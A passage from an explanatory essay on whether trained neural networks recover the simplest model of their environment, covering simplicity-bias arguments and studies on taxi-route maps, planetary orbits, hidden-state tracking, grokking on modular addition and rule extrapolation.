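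Solomonoff induction soon learns to predict the binary digits of π, but a learner whose prior followed Lempel–Ziv complexity would give a long table of these digits hardly any probability, because a Lempel–Ziv compressor finds almost nothing to copy in them. The experiments on functions with seven inputs can't show whether networks favour low K or low Lempel–Ziv complexity, because each function is only 128 bits long and changing the universal machine could change K by more than that.

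The proponents reply that their result doesn't depend on Lempel–Ziv. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with the size of the smallest logical expression for it, and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input, so the bias is unlikely to be an artefact of one compression method. But these measures are computable too, and they differ in which regularities they detect. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure best captures the regularity of real data. In an earlier version of their paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and colleagues themselves said that much more work was needed to find out whether the connection to Solomonoff induction is "superficial or profound".

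Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that an untrained network's "information vantage point", their term, may consist of common computing operations, which would make functions built from a few such operations easy to reach. This would explain why the same kind of network does well on many kinds of data. They leave open whether the bias towards these functions extends to all short programs, and what it implies for practical training methods.

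Sterkenburg's objection succeeds against the claim that networks approximate Solomonoff's prior, but it doesn't affect the finding that weakening the bias made predictions worse. That finding requires only that the target functions be simple by some measure, and they are simple by Lempel–Ziv complexity. Unlike K, this measure can be calculated for a particular function, so we can check whether a network learns that function as easily as the theory predicts.

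## Do networks trained on an environment recover its simplest model?

A network can be biased toward simple functions in general and still not learn the short program that generated its data. To test this, researchers train a network on an environment with known rules, confirm that it predicts well, and then check whether it has learned the rules. They can do this by testing it in situations that were rare in training, examining its internal activity, or training it further on a related task.

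Good predictions alone are weak evidence that a network has recovered a model of its environment. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simple game. There are seven columns that hold up to 1,000 discs each, and players take turns dropping a disc into any column that isn't full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

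They therefore test longer continuations. A model of the environment should allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state. If the histories lead to different states, at least one continuation should distinguish them, as one more press does for the two dark states of the three-press lamp.

### A map of Manhattan

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues used taxi routes in Manhattan. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and a plain list of them would take only about 156,000 bits. Each training sequence gave a route's origin and destination, followed by its turns, such as north or south-west, but not the intersections along the way. A transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 91 million random routes.

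The network's most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and it almost always distinguished different states. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, it often allowed different continuations after each. It scored 0.50 on this test, which Vafa and colleagues call sequence compression, while the true map scores 1.

A map reconstructed from routes that the network generated had streets running in impossible directions and streets that would need flyovers. Routes from the true map, corrupted at the same error rate, gave a much more accurate reconstruction, so occasional errors don't explain these flaws. The network also performed poorly on detours. When random legal turns replaced 75% of its choices, only 74% of its routes stayed valid.

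In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same network's internal activity and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. To check that the network uses this information, they edited the activity to represent the taxi at another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then chose the turn that was correct from the new position. Inserting a random intersection had this effect in only 8%.

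Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to the network losing track of its current intersection. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, so it can confuse one with another when the signal for the correct one is weak. This signal is weakest late in a long route, when the destination is still far away. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

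This is a convincing reply to the claim that the network has no coherent map. The network is still an unreliable model of the streets, since it failed on many detours even with the stronger signal. Training also does little to remove the remaining errors, because a network that gives illegal turns a total probability of 0.1% loses only about 0.0014 bits per move by doing so.

### Orbits without Newton's law

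Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in systems outside its training data.

The simulations followed Newton's law, in which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

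m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output this force, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. For one sample of solar systems they got cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other wrong formulas. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time. They concluded that the network behaves as if it had a collection of special-case rules.

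The extra training may have damaged the representation it was supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) repeated the experiment but left the network unchanged and fitted a single linear formula to estimate the force from its activity. Across 50 test sets outside the training range, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The same method applied to the raw inputs gave 0.45, and the network with extra training gave 0.05. The extra training data contained stars of only one mass, and training on them weakened the network's representation of speed and distance.

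Extra training can also mislead in the other direction, by making a failed model look successful. In a supernova simulation that every network predicted badly, extra training cut the error in estimating energy from about 140% to 18%.

But a linear reading of force is limited evidence that the network recovered the simplest model. The readings were off by about 25% on average, and the formula that Internò and colleagues derived from them contained a 1/r² term plus a leftover expression involving distance and mass. A quantity can also be readable from a network's activity without affecting the network's predictions.

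### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for changes to the training that would make a transformer represent force accurately. They settled on three:

1. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for nearby positions. They supplied ordinary numbers instead.
2. With ordinary numbers, small errors build up when the network continues from its own predictions. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the network would learn to correct such errors.
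3. They let the network see only the last two positions. For short time steps, these are enough to determine the next position under Newton's laws.

With all three changes, a linear formula could compute the force from the network's activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). When the network was given 100 past positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit could now be computed with an R² of 0.998. That network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and predict the next one along it, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. It also predicted better than the network that encoded force, because a fit to many positions is less sensitive to noise.

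It is therefore unclear which model a network should have found. For one planet orbiting a fixed sun, a model based on ellipses and one based on forces give the same orbits, and both have short programs. Solomonoff induction would keep both, and no observation of such orbits would change the ratio of their weights. Observations could distinguish the models if planets noticeably pulled on one another, but Vafa and colleagues left those small pulls out of their simulations. The limit of two positions also supplies part of the answer, because whoever sets it has to know that two are enough.

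### Models that agents plan with

An agent's model of its environment has to predict the results of actions, including ones the agent rarely takes. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three systems that learn such models (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on simple simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a jointed arm. For each series of actions, they compared the internal states a model predicted with those it formed when given the actual results.

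DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards, but none of the systems solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully. To find out how TD-MPC2 earned its rewards, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that estimate rewards and suggest actions, and planned with its environment model alone. Versions with accurate models did as well as before. Versions that had learned the pendulum and the cart from images did much worse, partly because their models estimated velocities poorly. In the image-trained versions, the removed parts had been compensating for an inaccurate model, so a high reward is poor evidence that an agent has learned how its environment works.

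Results are more favourable for models that generate video. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested six of them, and five reproduced all three levels of physical law in the test when given two seconds of history. A model may generate a wrong video because it mistook the starting state, even if it has learned the correct law. The taxi network had the same problem when it lost track of its position, although its map was accurate.

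### Tracking hidden states

The clearest evidence that networks can recover an environment's structure comes from small random processes with hidden states. Suppose a process repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a coin toss. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle starts gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a coin toss that came up 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer now expects the coin toss next with a probability of 2/3 and the fixed 0 with a probability of 1/3. If the second symbol is also a 1, it must have come from the coin toss, so the next symbol is a 0.

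These probabilities over hidden states are called a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states whose possible belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activity reproduced the pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the pattern disappeared.

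Another process prints two coin tosses and then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. The second toss is fair whatever the first result was, but a predictor has to remember the first result to get the third symbol right. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) much more closely than they matched the differences between next-symbol predictions (R² of 0.31), so the network was keeping information that would help only later.

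These processes had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) attributes the patterns to a restricted form of that rule. The exact rule goes through a sequence one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes all the symbols in parallel.

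*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) tested whether networks learn an economical model in a larger experiment. Each training symbol, one of 432, combined the outputs of five hidden processes running in parallel. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 242 dimensions, but tracking the processes separately takes only 10. The trained network used about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results.

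The networks first learned to track each process separately, even when the processes depended on one another and separate tracking lost information. They added dimensions only later. This resembles a simplicity prior, but the experiment measures simplicity by number of dimensions rather than program length.

### From a stored table to an algorithm

In experiments on modular addition, networks replaced a memorised table with a rule. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so with 113 hours on the dial, 100 + 20 gives 7. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of a table of such calculations. The networks soon fitted every training example but failed on the rest of the table. After much longer training, they got almost all of the rest right too. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement grokking.

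In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside one of these networks, which had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It turned each number into angles on a few circles and combined the angles. Its score for a candidate answer c to the sum a + b was roughly

sum over several values of k of cos(2π × k × (a + b − c) / 113).

Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The network had been developing this algorithm well before its test results improved. Those results improved sharply once weight decay, the penalty on large weights, had removed the memorised answers.

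Storing the training answers would take about 26,000 bits, far more than the rule takes. Training moved towards a shorter description, but not to the shortest program on an ordinary computer, which would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Angles suit a network because it can combine them with a few multiplications and additions. As with universal machines, how simple a program is depends on the device that runs it.

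### Breaking one rule and keeping another

A further test is to give a network an input that breaks a rule its training data always followed. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) does this with artificial languages defined by several rules. In one language, every string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first. A prompt that begins with b breaks the rule about order. A network that has learned the two rules separately can still complete the string with equal numbers of each letter, but one that has learned only the overall pattern has no basis for doing so.

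The paper compares this behaviour with an ideal predictor inspired by Solomonoff's prior. The prompt rules out the program for the exact language, so weight shifts to other programs that fit both the training data and the prompt. If the shortest of these drop the rule about order and keep the rule about numbers, the ideal predictor will complete the string with equal numbers. This explains why keeping the unbroken rule can be rational, but a network that does so may be using another method.

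### Why some networks find the rule

The variety of the training data makes a large difference. Vafa and colleagues also trained taxi networks on shortest routes, and on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the length of each street. Beckmann and colleagues later examined these networks too.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections readable from the network's activity |
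|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest after random changes | 31 million | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random | 91 million | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The number of routes can't explain all of this, since ten times as many nearly shortest routes hardly helped. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, while one trained on artificially generated games did well. Strong players and efficient drivers avoid most possible situations, so their records can't rule out models that are wrong about those situations. The same is true of the records of an agent that always presses the lamp's button.

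Longer training helps if something favours the compact solution. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained transformers on the random taxi routes for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. An ordinary transformer reached a compression score of 0.65. Adding a second training goal, to make each internal state predictable from the previous state and the latest turn, raised the score to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under heavy detours from 85% to 95%. An ordinary transformer can look up any earlier symbol, so training without the second goal does little to make it summarise the past in a compact state.

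In the orbit experiments, moderate noise in the training inputs made predictions more stable, but too much obscured the signal. Noise also favoured the ellipse over the force law.

The rule also has to take little computation for the network to run. Modular addition takes only a few operations, but following a taxi through 99 turns means updating its position 99 times, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The taxi network works within this limit by carrying the taxi's position forward from one turn to the next.

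The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues included an even simpler environment, a walk along a line with five positions. Its program is tiny, yet when the transformer learned new tasks, it scored only 0.48 for treating histories that end at the same position alike. An LSTM, which updates one memory at every step, scored 0.78. If an environment's shortest program is very slow, like the exhaustive search that produces the list of chess results, no network can run it in a single pass, so a network can only store or approximate the answers.
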